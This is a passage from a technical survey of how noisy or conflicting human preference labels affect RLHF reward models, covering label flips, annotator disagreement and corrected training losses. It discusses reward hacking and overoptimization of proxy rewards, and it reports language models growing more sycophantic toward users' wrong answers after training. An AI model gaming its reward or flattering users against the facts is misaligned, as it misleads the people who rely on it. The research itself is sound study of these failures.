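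To see how common such gaps are, they used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a language model told to agree with the user and 64 from one told to correct them. They scored the answers with open reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

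They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n where the reward model had favored agreement and fell where it had favored correction. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. The best-of-n result is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward agreement carries over from one language model's answers to another's, though it is less surprising than it may sound because the same reward model both split the prompts and chose the answers.

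It is less certain that annotators caused the gap. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with trained reward models and didn't measure bias in the labels used to train them. They also didn't control for style, and the instruction to agree may have made answers more confident or encouraging. The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so annotators' preference for agreement, if it exists, isn't strong enough to decide every case.

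In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, human judges preferred the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. The study's answer pairs tested flattery in response to opinions, not agreement with factual mistakes, so the two results don't conflict. The language models tested as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human annotators with those models could therefore have made a shared error larger, even if it made the labels more consistent.

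### Whether random flips can strengthen a shared bias

In the simple model, random flips shrink $r$ and $bf$ together, so noise shouldn't change how much the learned reward depends on length relative to quality. But a real reward model may learn the two at different speeds, because a few labels are enough to learn length, while factual accuracy or good reasoning probably takes many more. If flips destroy most of the information in the labels, the reward model may learn little except the easy features, and random label errors would then become systematic errors in the reward.

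Wu provides some evidence for this. He randomly flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result, using an 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model (five seeds) and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model (three seeds). He tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The accuracy figures below are for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Loss of test accuracy (percentage points) | Pearson correlation of score and length |
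|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

According to Wu's fitted curves, the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In theory, random flips should halve small margins at a rate of 25% and larger margins at lower rates, so the Gemma figure is higher than expected. That figure depends on the shape of the curve Wu chose, because he tested no rates between 30% and 50%.

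Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair when 10% of labels are flipped but less so at 30%. The model trained on clean labels was only about 67% accurate, so the 4.5-point loss at 30% is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The flips mostly made the model less confident. Its confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs with clean labels to almost zero at 50% flips, but confident wrong predictions didn't become more common.

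The correlation between score and length is the most relevant result here, and it nearly doubled between 0% and 30% flips. Wu also reports that it grew from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% flips, but this compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. At 50% flips, the labels are random and contain no information about what annotators like, so any link between score and length must come from something else, such as how an almost untrained network responds to longer text.

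Even the rise to 0.29 may not mean that the reward model favors the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Wu calculated the correlations on pooled answers to all the test prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain how scores compare between prompts, so the model could score answers higher on prompts that tend to get longer ones. This wouldn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to one prompt. Repeating the calculation within prompts would show whether random flips strengthen a length bias.

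### Reversing the close pairs

Wu also compared two kinds of structured noise. He reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one condition and on the 30% with the largest in the other. The table shows how often DeBERTa then ranked a test pair differently from the clean model.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | 20% |
| 30% with the largest margins | 23% |
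| 30% with the smallest margins | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

Reversing the labels on close pairs did almost as much damage as randomizing every label. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs, where people are most likely to accept a swapped choice, are especially harmful.

Annotators who are unsure about a close pair still choose the better answer some of the time. If they chose at random on the closest 30% of pairs, they would reverse only 15% of all labels, and the labels on those pairs would not consistently favor either the better or the worse answer. Wu's condition introduces an extreme systematic error by reversing every label on those pairs, which teaches the reward model to prefer the worse answer whenever the difference is small.

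The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. At the start of training, each correct label moves a simple reward model toward the right ranking by an amount proportional to the pair's margin. If the margins are normally distributed, the closest 30% of pairs provide about 7% of the total movement and the widest 30% about 58%. Reversing the close pairs should leave 86% of the net movement, while reversing the wide ones should move the model slightly in the wrong direction. Wu found the opposite for both architectures. His margins presumably came from a trained reward model, which may rank pairs quite differently from the true reward, but this doesn't obviously explain why reversing the widest pairs did so little harm. The experiment needs repeating before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check first.

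### What the best-of-64 test can detect

Wu tested best-of-n selection on 200 prompts, with 64 answers to each from a small Gemma model. The clean reward model provided the gold reward. Selecting with it gained 0.335, and flipping 50% of the labels eliminated this gain. The proxy reward rose with n in every condition, which Wu compares to overoptimization, but the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the first, even if the scores are random numbers.

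The gold reward stopped improving, but Wu doesn't report that it declined. Best-of-64 is a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, so a decline could still appear with a larger n. The gold model is a more serious problem for studying shared errors. The clean model used as gold was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels as the proxies, so if the annotators favored length, it rewards length too. This design can measure the damage from random flips, but not the harm from errors already in the labels. Measuring that harm requires a gold reward from a source that doesn't share the annotators' biases, such as a check of factual accuracy.

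### Errors that appear only after optimization

An older study of simulated robots shows how a learned reward can look accurate until a policy optimizes it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained small neural networks on comparisons between robot movements and then used the learned rewards for reinforcement learning. There were three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. With 52,326 noiseless comparisons, the reward models were right on 93% to 98% of test pairs, yet the resulting policies did badly:

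| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth. These two criteria rank movements similarly in front of the face, but the optimized robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. As with the length example, a feature that tracked quality in the training data stopped doing so once the policy had moved far enough from that data. The learned rewards also scored these failed policies above policies trained on the true reward, so poor optimization wasn't the cause.

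Tien and colleagues then added four kinds of noise, one at a time. They sampled choices from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped 10% of labels, gave less weight to early parts of each movement, or skipped pairs in which both movements were poor. Skipping pairs removes data without making any label wrong. Test accuracy stayed high, and with Bradley–Terry choices and with skipped pairs it was at least as high as without noise. But the policies did much worse than with noiseless labels.

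They also found that the rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned without noise on movements like those in the training data, but further from it on the movements that the optimized policies produced. In the Bradley–Terry case, the noisy rewards also drove the policies further from the training data. This is stronger evidence than Wu's that random noise in labels can turn into harmful errors in the reward, because the true reward was known and the policies failed. It's unclear how much of this applies to language models, which start from a capable model and usually stay close to it under a KL penalty. The experiment also didn't correct for the information lost to noise, so it can't separate a harmful effect of noise from the effect of having less data.

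The gap between test data and optimized answers also makes it hard to confirm that a known bias is gone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

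The harm in this experiment came from the penalty, not from a length bias in the labels. The penalty may have done harm because short answers leave less room for caveats. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features are correlated, so pushing against one moves optimization toward the others. They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish between removing a bias, replacing it with another and overcorrecting it, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. Testing the optimized model's own answers can distinguish these cases if the tester also measures the other features.

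## Disagreement that comes from different values

When annotators want different things, a label can record one person's preference accurately and still contradict the gold reward. Standard training merges such labels into a single score. A policy optimized against that score can get worse for some people while still improving for others, so whether it is overoptimized depends on whose preferences define the gold reward.

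### When there is no single true score

Reliability only makes sense if each measurement estimates a true score. For example, a patient has one long-term blood pressure, no matter who takes the reading. Treating all disagreement between annotators as error assumes that each answer also has a single true reward that doesn't depend on the annotator.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 0.5 points of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 3. If everyone always picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the labels. The share of wrong labels depends on what counts as the truth:

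| Truth | Better answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's own preference | Depends on the annotator | 0% |
| The majority's preference | A | 40% |
| Average reward | B, by 0.9 | 60% |

Two annotators picked at random agree 52% of the time. The independent-error formula converts this to a flip rate of 40%, which counts the minority's preferences as errors. If the same annotators labeled the data again, each would give the same answers as before, and the estimated flip rate would be zero.

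With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model puts A ahead by 0.41, and would do so even if the minority preferred B by 300. Some inconsistency in each person's labels would help the model account for the strength of their preferences. If everyone followed their own Bradley–Terry model, the majority would pick A only 62% of the time, while the minority would pick B 95% of the time. B would then win 61% of the labels, and the reward model would put B ahead by 0.44.

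### Standard training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what reward models learn in such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They proved that, with unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The ranking matches Borda count because training makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

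In an example from their proof, three groups of people value three answers differently:

| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has more than twice the average utility of B, and a majority prefers A to each of the other two answers, but the reward model ranks B first by about 0.15. The Borda count depends only on how many answers each person ranks below A, so the largest group would have the same influence if it valued A at 3.1 instead of 10.

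Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and equally distributed for each one. Disagreement then behaves much like ordinary noise. Without those conditions, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose half of all people gain 3 units of utility from switching to another answer and the other half lose 1. The labels split evenly, although the switch raises average utility. If half instead gain 1 and the other half lose 3, the labels still split evenly, but the switch lowers average utility.

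Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the more favorable case in which each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Even then, comparisons lose some information about strength of preference. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose an answer that is a full point better for them 99.3% of the time, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility when there are many answers.

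They also show that a KL limit can make standard RLHF do much worse. In a version of their example with the same choice probabilities, 97% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Almost all comparisons involve C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original model rarely writes C and the KL limit keeps C rare, optimization favors B, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A. The example requires most comparisons to include an answer that the model rarely writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the comparisons match the model's own output.

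The choice of pairs can matter even without a KL limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers. Raising the share of one mediocre answer in the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even though preferences stay the same and the number of labels is unlimited.

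### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by having the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten possible reward values. A wide distribution is a sign that people disagree about the answer, or that their instructions lead to different judgments of it.

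The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model could often guess the instruction from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

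| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

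The cautious versions score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean. All of the improvement came from this step, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. This scoring effectively gives the harmlessness labels a veto, which is sensible for jailbreaks but is still a choice between values. The researchers didn't optimize a language model against these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold up under optimization.

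Siththaranjan and colleagues measured disagreement by the share of reward variance that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. This share has the same form as the reliability λ. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. The drop shows that the method detected the conflict, but it couldn't have identified the cause, because careless annotators would also widen the distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy decisions as a kind of hidden context.

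### Why annotators disagree

To find out how much disagreement is error, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Leaving out cases where annotators saw only ties or slight differences, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The main ones apart from refusals were:

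| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. When one answer is much longer than the other, it is easy to attribute any split to length, even one caused by careless clicking.

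Their evidence on reward models is stronger. A good reward model should give two answers similar scores when people are divided between them. The researchers tested whether a small gap between the scores identified the pairs that people disagreed on, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. Standard reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote didn't fix this, even though those labels contain the disagreements.

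Their own distributional reward models identified divided pairs only modestly well, scoring between 0.58 and 0.65, and mostly predicted preferences about as accurately as standard models. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57, and its accuracy at predicting preferences was 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with about 65% to 68% for standard models.

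### Telling values from mistakes

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors, removes them, and models the remaining variation as a distribution. This filter can miss factual mistakes made by annotators whose labels are consistent.

Asking annotators the same question again can expose unstable preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a stable answer may only reflect a stable reading of the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both would answer consistently. The right fix there would be clearer instructions, whereas a real difference in values might call for different answers for different people.

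Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. There were 107 prompts, each judged by three people. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which can mean Malaya's in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963.

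The 79% figure is weak evidence of differing values, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion. The study does show that several answers are often good enough, which a dataset of forced choices can't record.

Conflicting values may also cause the kind of error that optimization exploits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in initial experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. This resembles the hypothesis that random label flips leave only the easy features learnable. If annotators' opposing views on substance cancel out, a weak shared taste for formatting could decide which answer scores higher.

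### Overoptimized for whom

Definitions of reward hacking take the true reward as given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, compares the learned reward with a "true but unobserved utility". Under the formal definition restated in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a proxy is hackable with respect to a true reward if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The same proxy can therefore be hackable with respect to one group's reward and not another's.

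The three-answer example shows how far the curves can diverge. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equally often, and the developer optimizes the learned reward with a KL penalty of weight κ. As before, $t = 1/\kappa$ measures the strength of optimization.

| t | Utility for 60% | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 67% |
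| 2 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 76% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 80% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 84% |
| No limit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 90% |

Light optimization mostly removes C, and heavier optimization replaces A with B. Average utility rises and then falls below its starting point, even though every annotator reported their preference correctly and the number of labels was unlimited. The largest group's utility rises and falls in the same way. The middle group does best under the heaviest optimization, while the smallest group's utility falls at first and then recovers.

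The last column gives the chance that a random person prefers the policy's answer over C, counting ties as half. This win rate never declines because it doesn't measure how much the largest group loses when B replaces A. The win rates in AlpacaFarm have the same limitation.

Using a language model judge instead of people still involves choosing whose preferences to use. When Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs where people disagreed and only one answer complied with a sensitive request, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If that judge supplied the gold reward, a shift toward refusals would count as a loss of quality, even for users who wanted refusals.

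Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, state their choice of gold reward openly. They define it as the average of a set of human ratings, and when one rater's scores serve as the proxy, they leave that rater out of the average. If $J$ is this gold reward, $r$ the proxy and $d$ the KL divergence, the gain from very light optimization is approximately

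$$\sqrt{2d}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}$$

They add a second term for curvature. Replacing $J$ with one group's average rating would give a separate forecast for that group. But they tested forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2, so the method can't identify which group's quality will eventually decline.

### One target or several

A developer who releases one model for everyone has to combine people's preferences, and Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average reward. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of a person's rewards. Shifting that zero point doesn't change the ranking by average reward, but it can change who counts as worst off, and therefore the result of a rule that maximizes the lowest reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids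 this problem, and equal weights are the natural default. They add that a shared standard may be better than personalization in matters of truth or safety.

One objection is that ordinary preference datasets don't contain enough information to find the average. Averaging also requires a common scale, on which a gain of 10 for one person outweighs a gain of 3 for each of three others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but their main example shows the risk of giving strong preferences too little weight. If most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes, standard training teaches it to say less about grants for low-income students, which slightly benefits the majority and greatly harms the students who need the money.

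An average can also hide losses to a subgroup. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over people with different preferences produces inaccurate rewards and poor results for subgroups, and they propose personalized rewards instead. Optimization can make the problem worse. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) finds that a common way of normalizing rewards during training favors majority preferences.

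Average utility is still a reasonable basis for deciding when to stop optimizing a shared model, but researchers should also report separate curves for any large groups they can identify. In the three-answer example, stopping at t = 2 gives nearly the highest average utility but leaves the smallest group 40% worse off than before optimization.

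## Corrections for noisy labels and what they can repair

A corrected training loss can restore the reward margins that random label flips compress, provided that developers know the flip rate. It can't recover the information lost to the flips, and it doesn't reduce errors that annotators share. Shrinking uncertain scores addresses a different problem, which is that heavy optimization finds answers whose scores are too high by chance. This method requires an estimate of each score's uncertainty, which developers usually get from an ensemble of reward models. The estimate misses any error that all the models make.

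### Three losses on one pair

Suppose answer A's true reward is 2 points higher than answer B's. Annotators choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, and 25% of their choices are then reversed at random. A wins 69% of the recorded comparisons instead of 88%, so ordinary training gives A a reward only 0.80 points higher than B's.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare three losses that allow for flips. Let $m$ be the margin by which the reward model favors the recorded winner, so that the ordinary loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, label smoothing and the debiased loss both reduce to the ordinary loss plus a simple term:

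$$\text{label smoothing:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m$$

$$\text{debiased loss:}\quad \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

$$\text{noise-aware likelihood:}\quad -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Label smoothing penalizes large margins. If A's recorded share of wins is $P$, smoothing with unlimited labels gives A a lead equal to the log-odds of $(1-2\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon$. The flips had already changed the true probability by the same formula, so smoothing acts like a second round of flips and reduces A's lead from 0.80 to 0.39. Smoothing mainly helps by stopping a reward model from becoming very confident based on a few labels.

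The debiased loss favors large margins, but its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the original labels. With the right ε and unlimited labels, it therefore recovers A's true lead of 2. The noise-aware likelihood also recovers this lead, because it compares the recorded labels with a prediction that already includes the flips. Its average differs from the ordinary loss on the original labels, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but the correct margin still minimizes that average.

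The losses react very differently to a surprising label. If the reward model scores the recorded winner 5 points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes the margin up with a slope of 0.99. The slope is 0.74 with smoothing and 1.49 with the debiased loss. It is only 0.01 with the noise-aware likelihood, because under that model the label is far more likely to be flipped than correct. The debiased loss pushes harder on every label, including the wrong ones, and works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

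With few labels, both the debiased loss and the noise-aware likelihood can overshoot. If A and B are compared only 10 times, A wins 8 or more about 36% of the time. With 25% flips, even a perfect answer is expected to win only 75% of its recorded comparisons, so when A wins 8 or more, both losses keep falling as A's lead grows without limit. The ordinary loss does this only if A wins all 10, which happens 2.5% of the time. A real reward model shares parameters across pairs, which limits the overshooting, but the corrected losses probably need more regularization than the ordinary one.

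### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The table shows the margins learned from unlimited labels when the true flip rate is 25%. The last three columns apply to both the debiased loss and the noise-aware likelihood.

| True margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothing at 25% | Corrected for 20% | Corrected for 25% | Corrected for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.71 |
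| 3 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.97 | 3.00 | No limit |

Assuming too low a noise rate leaves some of the compression in place. Assuming too high a rate is riskier, because the largest margins then grow without limit. Estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 37%, so a developer correcting that dataset could easily make either mistake.

A flip rate calculated from disagreement between annotators is probably too high to use in the correction, because it includes ordinary disagreement about close pairs. The Bradley–Terry labels of Aouad and colleagues need no correction. Correcting for the 33.6% that differ from the noiseless labels would give an unlimited margin to every pair whose true margin is above 0.68.

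Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation. The debiased loss can't be the cross-validation criterion, because raising the assumed ε lowers it for any model that mostly agrees with the labels. The noise-aware likelihood doesn't have this problem. If the dataset contains enough clear-cut pairs, a model can estimate ε along with the rewards, much as Hausman and colleagues did with survey data.

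No single ε is right if the flip rate is higher for close pairs, as it probably is with human annotators. Suppose half the pairs have a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 5%, while the other half have a true margin of 0.5 and a flip rate of 45%. If the loss corrects for the average flip rate of 25%, the learned margin grows without limit on the clear pairs and is 0.10 on the close ones. The ordinary loss would have given 2.28 and 0.05, so the correction makes the clear pairs worse and barely improves the close ones.

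### What the restored margins change

Restoring the margins can correct the ranking when annotators compared answers in chains. In the earlier example, a 25% flip rate reversed the order of C and D, whose true leads over A were 3 for C and 5 for D. Correcting for the true flip rate restores those leads. Smoothing leaves C and D in the wrong order, with leads of 0.62 for C and 0.50 for D.

But none of these losses prevents the failure that seemed most likely to cause a decline in gold reward. In the example with 100 rare, bad kinds of answer, at least one of them outscored the good, common kind about 99% of the time after 25% of the labels were flipped. All three losses give a larger margin to whichever answer won a larger share of its comparisons with the reference answer, so they rank the answers in the same order and the 99% figure doesn't change. The debiased loss could worsen the problem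 under reinforcement learning, because a bad kind of answer that happened to win 8 of its 10 comparisons would get an unlimited score.

Corrections also don't remove biases that labelers share. A perfect correction for flipped labels restores a shared bias toward length along with the true reward. The correction also makes the rewards larger, so a corrected reward model could show more overoptimization than an uncorrected one under the same KL penalty.

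### Tests of the corrected losses

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the gold reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, with 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives the final average gold reward.

| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flips | Smoothing, 40% flips | Debiased loss, 40% flips |
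|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The debiased loss recovered most or all of the performance lost to the flipped labels. Smoothing helped with PPO but hurt with DPO. However, the task was easy, with scores close to the maximum, and the researchers gave the debiased loss the exact flip rate.

They also measured gold reward at five points during DPO training, the closest thing in these studies to a gold reward curve. With the ordinary loss and noisy labels, gold reward fell from 0.93 at 200 steps to 0.72 at 400, then recovered to 0.88 and stayed there. This dip and recovery differs from the steady decline of overoptimization, and the results are reported by training step rather than KL divergence.

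Symmetric losses don't require ε at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$, such as the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{m})$. The average loss after flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

so flips rescale the loss and add a constant, and the best reward model is the same as before. The price is that the scale of the rewards disappears. If A wins 51% of its comparisons with B, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, just as it does if A wins 99%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the ranking survives and that any correctly ranked reward yields a policy better than the original model. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons of every possible pair. In the chain example, where nobody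 compared C with D, nothing would determine which of them ranked first.

In a test where each image showed a handwritten digit and its reward was that digit, flipping 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the ordinary loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The networks trained for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, which gave them far more opportunity to memorize flipped labels than the usual single pass. In a second test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained for one pass over 20,000 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. The table shows the win rates.

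| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Debiased | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The debiased loss did no better than the ordinary one, even though it used the actual rate of added flips. This conflicts with the movie review results. One possible reason is that both datasets already contained errors, so the rate of added flips understated the total. Another is that a single pass over the data may be too short for the different losses to produce very different models. The sigmoid loss did best, but it was already ahead without added flips, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to noise.

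Shuffling the order of the answers also makes the method robust to annotators who favor whichever one appears first. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the pair, which include errors that favor long answers.

### Reversing, removing and grading labels

Other methods look for individual labels that are wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different orders, then averaged the margins by which they scored each pair's chosen response above the rejected one. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favored the rejected response. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative margins.

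Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the most contradicted labels did worse than guessing, and that reversing those labels made it better than guessing. They then trained language models using PPO with no KL penalty. The KL divergence rose steadily when the suspect labels had been reversed or smoothed, but with the ordinary reward model it rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. In GPT-4 evaluations, the language models trained with the corrected labels did much better on harmful prompts and slightly better on helpful ones.

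The steadier training is encouraging, but the study had no gold reward, and a rapid rise in KL divergence isn't the same as a fall in quality. Reversing a label also replaces an annotator's judgment with a vote by models trained on the same annotators' labels. Suppose most annotators favor length, and a careful one picks a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one. The ten models' vote may reverse that label, which would strengthen the bias toward length.

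In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a loss that gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, and they drop the labels with the highest loss. They show why a half-trained model has trouble finding the wrong labels. If 30% of labels are flipped and annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the model's prediction must be within 4 percentage points of the best possible one to guarantee that a wrong label has a higher loss than a right one. They report that flipping 40% of labels lowered their method's win rate by no more than 4%.

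The optimal transport method of Pan and colleagues compares each label with those of similar examples. It matches labeled examples to model predictions, and it penalizes a match more if the two texts are far apart or if the label and the prediction disagree. It has to match only a set share of the data, so it can leave out labels that disagree with their neighbors. The method worked best when the share left out was close to the flip rate. In their tests, mean squared error on held-out labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

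These gains may be larger than a developer would see when training from scratch. Pan and colleagues trained a small network on the internal representations of an existing reward model, which had presumably already learned to separate good answers from bad ones. After reinforcement learning, the safety scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. They attribute the lower baseline scores to reward hacking, but they report only final scores, so readers can't tell whether quality had peaked and then declined. They also note that the method could fail if errors resemble consistent preferences. A shared preference for length would produce such errors, because similar examples would be mislabeled in similar ways.

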